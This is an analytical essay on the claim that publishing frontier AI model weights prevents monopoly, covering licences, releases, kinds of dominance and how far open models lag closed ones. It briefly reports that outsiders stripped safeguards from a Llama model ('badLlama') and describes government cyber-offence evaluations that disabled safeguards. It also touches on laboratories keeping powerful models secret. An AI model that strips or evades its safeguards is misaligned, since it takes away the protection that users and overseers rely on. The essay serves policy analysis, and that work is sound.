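# The anti-monopoly argument for releasing frontier AI model weights openly

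## What model weights are and what releasing them allows

The anti-monopoly argument for open AI is that no single company or government can dominate the technology if developers publish the weights of their most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Meta, Mozilla and Nvidia have made versions of the argument. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compares AI to the browser wars in his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). He writes that one company tried to control access to the web, an open community stopped it, and the same contest has begun over AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed an open letter in July 2026 against restrictions on open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

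Legislators, regulators and boards judging this claim for a particular release need to know what others receive when a developer publishes weights. They also need to know whose dominance the release is supposed to prevent, and over whom.

### Weights, training and inference

To run a language model, software turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values, called weights, through multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A model's size, given in "parameters", is roughly the number of weights it has. Running a model requires its weights, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Open-Access AI* (2024), and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can do it.

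Training sets a model's weights, which start out close to random. The training software takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large model goes through this for trillions of tokens. Inference means using the finished model to get answers or work, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Both training and inference need processing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, and whoever runs the model then pays for the inference behind each answer.

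Kimi K3 shows how large a model's weights can be. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched it as an online service in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at the common precision of two bytes per weight. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight. Rounding weights to fewer bits, known as quantisation, reduces the memory a model needs. K3 also divides much of its network into 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the others. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of the file.

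Anyone can download openly released weights, but not everyone has the hardware to run them. Smaller open models run on modest machines but are less capable. Mozilla compared the best scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, at each level of hardware. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three below.

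Developers can also fine-tune or distil a released model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further to change what it does. Some methods can adapt a general model to a special task in hours on one high-end chip, according to AI Central's newsletter explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Fine-tuning can also be a major project. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by training K3 further across hundreds of fields, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer can distil a closed model through its paid service until the provider notices and closes the account. Open weights remove that risk and also let the developer read the probability the model gave to every candidate token, which teaches the new model more than the finished text does.

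### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers send text to the developer's servers, or a partner's, and get text back. The provider sees the traffic, sets the price, decides which uses to refuse and can withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code.

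The first gain is privacy. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on machines it controls, so its records never reach an outside company.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also alter the model in ways its maker would not allow. Some closed providers offer fine-tuning, but only on their own servers and under their own rules. Nobel and colleagues contrast this with "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama from which outsiders had removed the safeguards. A downloaded model can lack safeguards even if no one has removed them. When the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that the download does not include the safeguards built into its online service, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), so whoever hosts the model has to build replacements.

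Users can also keep downloaded weights permanently, which is probably the benefit that bears most directly on monopoly. AI Central mentions the risk that a laboratory drops a model on 60 days' notice, and describes a day when Anthropic retired two Claude models and every application built on them had to move or break. Governments can interrupt supply too. According to the same report on Mistral, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026. Such an order can stop a service, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. The downloader keeps only that version, though, and its maker has no obligation to supply the next one.

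Finally, a downloader can offer the model to others if the licence permits. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Buyers had little choice of price that day, because most providers charged the same as Moonshot, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

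### Open weights, open source and licences

Many people call releases of model weights "open source", but most provide less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition for software, under which anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. Its definition for AI, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

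Prominent developers rarely go that far. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the required data recipe. Some fully open models exist. AI Central names OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

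The missing training data limits how independent a downloader can become. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have built Llama 3 from Llama 2, because weights without data let people adjust a model but not build the next generation. They overstate the limit when they add that changing a model's architecture is impossible with the weights alone. Moonshot started from K3's weights and replaced some of its internal layers to make K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot also had K3's data, its own staff and its own training systems, so this does not show that an outsider could do the same.

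Licences set a second limit, and they vary a good deal. OpenAI's gpt-oss carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use, commercial or not. Meta's Llama 3.2, by contrast, was off limits to companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agreed. For K3, Moonshot AI grants everyone the right to run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two main conditions:

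- A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The first condition matters more for competition. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls its threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot therefore keeps some control over who may compete with it in selling K3, but not over a bank or an army that runs K3 for itself.

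AI Central, writing in mid-2026, saw permissive licences becoming the norm. Since then, some of the strongest releases have had more restrictive ones. Moonshot's licence for K2, in July 2025, had only the display rule. Z.ai published GLM-5 under the permissive MIT licence but GLM-5.3 under one of its own. Two companies are too few to establish a trend, but anyone assessing a release should read its licence rather than rely on the word "open". Moonshot, to its credit, calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source", as Willison points out.

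### Who publishes weights, and who does not

The table shows the main open-weight releases as of early December 2026. The date for GLM-5.3 comes from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers Xiaomi's release, and *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (Hindustan Times, 2026) covers Meta's.

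| Model | Developer | Weights available | Size, licence or successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters; own licence; K3.1 Pro followed in early November |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | By September 2026 | DeepSeek has since added V4.1 Flash |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 4 September 2026 | Own licence |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | September 2026 | Part of a family with a Flash version |
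| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | About 1 November 2026 | About 1 trillion parameters |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, United States | 10 August 2026 | Meta keeps other Muse models closed |

The list is still growing. Amazon presented its first open-weight model in early December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). Nvidia has announced Nemotron 4 but does not plan to release the first version until early 2027. A model can be announced months before its weights are available, and people gain the powers described above only once they can download them.

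The strongest models from the large American laboratories remain closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the month's launches: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and three models in Google's Gemini 4 line. Customers can use these models only through a service. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed in the same way, although the company's open Qwen models are among the most popular in the world. Other developers have built more than 170,000 models on them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI each publish the weights of some models and keep others, so "open" describes a particular model rather than a company.

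K3 was never the best model available. Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by most estimates the leading open models are some months behind the frontier, the highest capability that exists at the time. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows K3 in 22nd place overall in late November on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top ten places, and the newer K3.1 Pro was 29th. Arena votes measure users' preferences, which can differ from the models' capabilities.

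### Four kinds of dominance

Dominance is power that others cannot check. People who warn about dominance in debates over open weights often fear different things, and releasing a model's weights may ease one of these fears but not another.

A firm dominates a market when it can raise prices, worsen terms or shut out a rival product because buyers have no adequate alternative.

Research dominance is the power a firm gains over rival developers by doing research faster. It could arise from self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. A firm with better systems would then improve them faster, and its lead would grow even if its customers could easily switch to a competitor.

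International dominance is the power of one state over others. It may rest on military or economic superiority, or simply on the ability to cut other countries off from systems they rely on.

Domestic dominance is a government's power over its own citizens. Censorship and surveillance have always needed many people to carry them out, and some of those people refuse or leak information. A government that can use AI for this work depends less on their cooperation.

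K3 shows how widely these can differ. Its release seems to reduce market dominance, though how much is unclear, because a business that dislikes its supplier's terms can run a capable model itself or buy access from several hosts, subject to Moonshot's licence.

Dominance in research is harder to reduce by releasing weights. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. Moonshot had that help before anyone else could download K3. The release later gave rivals the same tool, but the leading laboratories also got it, and they already had stronger ones.

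If it has the hardware, a government such as Kenya's or Brazil's can run K3 without the US or China being able to switch it off. K3 also strengthens a Chinese company's position, which some US officials consider a loss.

The same government's domestic security service can also download K3. It may adapt the model to read intercepted messages, and if it keeps the system in-house, neither of the licence's two main conditions applies. Journalists and opposition groups have the same legal right to download the model, but few own a machine that can run it.

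## The argument that open weights prevent domination

### From OpenAI's founding to the 2026 letter

The argument is older than today's open-weight models. When OpenAI's founders announced their non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which made wide distribution conditional on safety. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's own site (OpenAI, 2015) carries the original date but omits that condition, and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

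OpenAI's founders encouraged its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents, but they did not promise to release trained models. They also wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Such a laboratory protects people only if it keeps its word, whereas spreading the technology is supposed to work even if the leader turns out to be selfish. Publishing research was normal among AI developers at the time. Chatham House recalls that in 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom still described the leading developers as highly open.

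Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the argument to model weights in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The essay came out with a new generation of Meta's Llama models, and Meta claimed the largest was the first open model to reach the frontier. Zuckerberg wrote that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as TIME reported. He predicted that if every developer kept its weights private, a few big companies would have the leading models, hostile states would steal them, and startups, universities and small businesses would go without.

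Meta had its own reasons to argue this. Zuckerberg traced his preference for open models to Meta's struggle with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue there. Two bills then pending, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would have limited what companies like Meta could release.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US administration was considering limits on American access to open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. The possible measures included trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter credits competition with keeping the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated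 in a few hands". It warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they say the right response "is not to prohibit open weights".

The letter had 35 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). They include chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave, and developers such as Meta and Mistral. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic did not sign, and said three days later that it had never advocated a ban, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Chip makers and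 cloud companies earn money from open models no matter who trains them, so the long list shows that many businesses expect to lose from a ban but is weaker evidence that open weights limit anyone's power. Mozilla reported that by September policymakers in Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), arguing that no single superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could serve everyone, because people's values conflict. He concludes that safety depends on a balance of power, in which many people and businesses have AI agents that check one another. He opposes restrictions on open models, including foreign ones, but says only that Meta itself will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) named two of these models, Muse Glimmer and a version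 of Muse Spark 1.2 that was to follow within weeks.

Much of the distribution the essay describes would happen through Meta's services. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute. These people would share in the benefits of AI as Meta's customers, without the independence of someone who downloads the weights.

Some advocates have no large model to sell. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares closed AI to a home whose landlord can change the terms at any time. It also draws a comparison with the browser wars, where it says competition from Firefox cut Internet Explorer's share from 95% to 55% within a few years. That comparison is limited because few people can run Kimi K3, whereas anyone with an ordinary computer could run Firefox. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures, warns that rushing into the wrong kind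 of regulation can concentrate power. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital-rights group Access Now argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, is more concerned with authoritarian governments than with companies. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he imagines a dissident planning a protest with an AI model. If she uses a closed model, her plans go to a company and the authorities can demand them, whereas an open model running on her laptop keeps them there. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need.

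### The premises

None of these texts sets out the whole argument step by step. Together they rely on five premises, which can fail separately.

| | Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concentrated control of advanced AI is dangerous. | Open weights and the power of states; Whether wider access produces a balance of power or a race |
| 2 | If developers keep their weights closed, control will become concentrated. | Whether open models have weakened the largest firms in the market |
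| 3 | Releasing weights gives others nearly the same capability as the leader. | How far open models trail the best closed ones; The computing power, staff and data that a release does not share; Whether developers will keep releasing their best models |
| 4 | Those others can use that capability to check the leader. | Whether open models have weakened the largest firms in the market; Open weights and the power of states; Whether wider access produces a balance of power or a race |
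| 5 | The harm that a release adds is smaller than the harm it prevents. | How much misuse a release adds; Deciding on a release that cannot be recalled |

**Premise 1** has support well beyond the advocates of open weights. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worries about a few powerful players controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Several critics of the argument share this worry but doubt that open weights would solve the problem, so they mostly dispute premises 3 and 4. Meredith Whittaker, in a piece for the AI Now Institute (2026), which she co-founded, calls open-source AI "rhetorical reassurance" that cannot deliver what its supporters promise. Udbhav Tiwari was more hopeful in an earlier piece for the institute, where he wrote that openness could be a cornerstone of efforts against corporate consolidation,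 though "not a panacea". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a research commons with its own frontier-scale compute and top staff as well as access to the models. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that more people can use AI while the same companies still own the strongest systems.

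**Premise 2** is weaker than it sounds. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Anthropic or Google, so several closed developers may limit one another's power without anyone publishing weights. Zuckerberg lists competing frontier laboratories, with different values in their models, as a further safeguard. The premise is more convincing when applied to states, because one government can give orders to every laboratory on its territory, as the United States did when it restricted OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026. Foreign users could therefore depend on a single state even if five laboratories compete there.

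On **premise 3**, Zuckerberg writes in his 2024 essay that large institutions can keep dangerous users in check "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models". That condition is harder to meet if, as he writes in his 2026 essay, even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He means this as a reason not to slow American laboratories down, but if he is right, people who rely on an open model several months behind the frontier do not have nearly the same capability as the leader. The two statements can both be right if the value of a lead depends on the use. A hospital that sorts its records with AI may lose little by waiting half a year, while a rival laboratory may lose a great deal.

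Krikorian, who supports open weights, raises another problem for premise 3. He argues that power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the leader's version of that software.

Premise 4 conflicts with part of the defence of premise 5. In both essays, Zuckerberg answers the fear of misuse by arguing that governments and large institutions will have more compute than criminals, so they will get more out of the same model and be able to stop the criminals. But premise 4 requires that people with less compute than the leader can still check the leader.

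Suppose a laboratory, a foreign government and a criminal gang all run the same open model. The laboratory has ten times the government's compute, and the government has a hundred times the gang's. Zuckerberg's reasoning implies that the government can contain the gang, but it also implies that the laboratory can outmatch the government.

Both premises hold if several large institutions have compute on roughly the leader's scale and the gang does not. That depends on who owns the data centres, which a release of weights does not change. A company's home government is better placed than this example suggests because it can also use courts and police, which rival firms and foreign states usually cannot. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a related objection to the 2024 essay in TIME. He said that some of the large actors are authoritarian states, which would probably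 use models like Llama to hold on to power.

Premise 5 also requires comparing two harms that are hard to measure in the same way. Investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack to a particular open model. But nobody can observe a monopoly that a release prevented, so supporters of the release have to estimate how likely the monopoly would have been without it.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

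The argument is most persuasive when a developer neither releases nor sells its model. Zuckerberg accepts that releasing capable models is risky, but he writes that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading laboratories training powerful models "and keeping them for themselves", because no other system could check them.

When a company sells a closed model as a service, customers can still use much the same capability as the developer's own staff, researchers can test the model, and rivals can see how far behind they are. A laboratory that kept the model to itself could use it to find security flaws or design the next model, and outsiders might not know it existed. Moonshot had a small, temporary advantage of this kind when an early K3 optimised its kernels before the release. A laboratory that never released anything could keep such an advantage and add to it.

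Publishing weights can reduce this danger if the laboratory releases the model, or if competitors close behind release theirs, which keeps the hidden lead small. A law that only permits open weights does not by itself cause either to happen.

Other remedies do not require releasing the weights. The laboratory could sell access to the model, which would end the secrecy but leave the developer in control. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that officials can prepare defences. This would give one other powerful institution access, but it would not help foreign states, or citizens who fear that government. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose reaction to the essay appears in Fortune (2026), wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. If the pause were effective, nobody would train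 the secret model.

Secret models are therefore a good reason for some kind of outside access. They are a reason to publish weights only if publishing works better than the alternatives, or if the alternatives are politically infeasible.

### Three conclusions people draw

Advocates use the same argument to support three different conclusions:

1. Governments should not ban open weights.
2. Developers should release some of their models.
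3. The leading developer should release its most capable model.

The first argument, against restricting open models, needs the least evidence. A legislator can oppose a ban because it would hurt small businesses, or because it would not work, without believing that open weights do much to limit the largest firms. The Open Source Initiative argues that restrictions would push startups towards a handful of closed suppliers. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns against government favouring one kind of AI over another. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" in regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla 2024). None of these arguments requires open models to match the frontier.

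The second conclusion requires that open models be good enough for some important purpose and that releasing them add little harm. Gladstein's dissident, for example, needs a private model that can help her plan a protest, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world.

The third conclusion requires all five premises to hold for the most capable model that exists, which is also the model whose dangers people have had the least time to study. If the leader publishes it, every competitor gets it, including those in countries that the leader's government regards as hostile.

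| Text | Against a ban? | For releasing some models? | For releasing the leader's best model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding statement, 2015 | Does not discuss one | Encourages publishing papers and code, not models | No |
| Zuckerberg's essay, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Comes closest: Meta released a model that it claimed was at the frontier |
| Open letter on Microsoft's site, July 2026 | Yes | Praises such releases but commits no signatory to one | No |
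| Meta's essay, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, "some" | No |
| Mozilla's joint statement | Warns against the wrong regulation | Supports openness, but signatories differ on how to release models | No |

The letter's conclusion is modest enough that OpenAI and Google could sign it without contradicting their own practice, since a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still keep its best weights private. Anthropic refused to sign, though its stated position is also compatible with the first conclusion.

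Meta's 2026 essay is harder to interpret because its argument supports more openness than Meta promises. If the most dangerous thing a leading laboratory can do is keep a powerful model for itself, one might expect Meta to commit to publishing its best model, but it commits only to publishing "some" models. Zuckerberg could reply that Meta won't be keeping its strongest models for itself, because it will offer them to the public as a service. That is a fair reply, but it is an argument for wide access that closed developers can make just as well.

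A company that opposes a bill by warning of monopoly has usually argued only for the first conclusion. A legislator can accept that conclusion and still doubt that OpenAI should publish the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra. Likewise, a regulator who thinks publishing Astra would be reckless still needs a separate reason to ban gpt-oss.

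## How far open models trail the best closed ones

Premise 3 of the argument is that releasing weights gives others nearly the same capability as the leader. Recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about two months to about eight. The estimates differ partly because open models are further behind in some fields than in others, and partly because the estimation methods differ.

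### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the release.

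The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. A release-day figure therefore understates how far behind a hospital or ministry that relies on open models will be most of the time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, averages the lag over the whole cycle using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average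 lag was four months, or six if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

Six months seems the better figure for premise 3, since a model that wins in one resample out of twenty is probably worse. Epoch's measure of the gap in points also suggests this. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

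A lag in months can also miss a sudden improvement in the best closed model, because it gives only the age of the closed model that the open one has matched. In mid-June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier, scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51. Anyone judging a release should therefore consider the gap in both months and points.

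### Current estimates

Governments have run some of the most careful tests, many of them on hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2 across several fields and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it.

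The results for that one model show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

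AISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Overall, it estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. In 2025 it had found a lag of six to ten months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) was the first government test of Kimi K3. On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The assessment also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The leading US models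 got as far as running code of their own choosing in an average of 20 cases, and K3 never did. The assessment doesn't estimate the lag in months.

Open models do no better in later measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

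Mozilla estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months in general capability, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Raschka measured how far individual open models lagged on the day they were released, and found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, also Chinese, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026. Ergo is the strongest American open model on the index Raschka used, so an American agency that cannot use Chinese models should plan for a lag of about six months, rather than the three months for Kimi K3.

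A steady trend is hard to find in these figures. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and slightly higher in a later estimate, whereas AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed how easily relying on one index can lead to the wrong conclusion. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for 3 December 2026 was the 93 days given above.

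### Why public benchmarks may flatter open models

In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched closed models that were about two months old, according to the company's own figures. CAISI tested the same model and estimated that it was about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

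One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the tests they expect people to quote. Epoch thinks developers of open models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones. The post *how far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are rough but support the same conclusion as CAISI's.

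Private tests can instead underestimate open models. A tester who wants to keep the questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company's servers, which may run the model badly. The LessWrong post raises this possibility, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, though, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it had rented or controlled, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

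Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set shouldn't be used for all models. For example, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, which is now too easy to reveal much of a gap.

The research firm RedMonk instead looks at when open models became good enough for practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It uses the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard and thinks open models reached it five to eight months later, between April and July 2026. For companies whose work needs only that level, the gap has closed permanently.

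The K3 assessment measures the gap that matters to a rival laboratory, because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to find their full capability. Ordinary customers cannot use that full capability, so K3 is further behind what Anthropic or OpenAI can do in-house than behind what they offer the public.

### From months to capability

A four-month lag matters more when the best closed model is improving faster. METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months and the best open model is *L* months behind, the best closed model's task length doubles *L/D* times during the lag. It can therefore handle tasks 2^(*L/D*) times as long as the open model can.

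| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times as long | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 23 |

As the first row shows, if progress speeds up while open models stay exactly four months behind, the gap in capabilities widens.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that open models trail the best closed ones by about 5.7 months in offensive cyber skills, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Since 2024, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete has also doubled about every 5.7 months, so the best closed models can complete tasks about twice as long as open models can. At the slower pace Lyptus measured over the whole period since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would mean tasks only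 about 1.5 times as long.

A lag well below the doubling time favours the argument, because the ratio stays below two and an open model can do much of what the leader can. A lag of two or three doublings counts heavily against it. Research dominance is the most sensitive case, because if a laboratory's own models speed up its research, *D* falls and the ratio rises unless open developers also speed up and shorten *L*.

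The formula assumes steady exponential growth, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful or dangerous. The formula also leaves out how much compute each side uses for inference. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, more than the factor of two that separates open models from closed ones. Someone with a weaker model and plenty of compute might make up much of the difference this way, unless the leader also uses more.

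### Models used only inside a company

All of these estimates count from the day a developer makes a closed model public, or at least publishes its scores. The developer's staff may have been using the model for some time before then. Epoch and Raschka both mention this as a reason the true gap may be larger than their figures.

If a laboratory uses each new model internally for three months before selling it, the four-month lag becomes seven months, and with a doubling time of four months, the ratio rises from 2 to about 3.4. The three-month figure is an assumption. The ratio would be 2.4 with one month of internal use and 5.7 with six.

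Developers of open models also have private versions, and Moonshot used an early version of K3 to work on K3's own kernels. That early access doesn't help people waiting for the weights, which Moonshot published 11 days after launching K3. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing open models and publishing their weights is growing overall, and that the reasons are shifting from safety review to commercial judgment.

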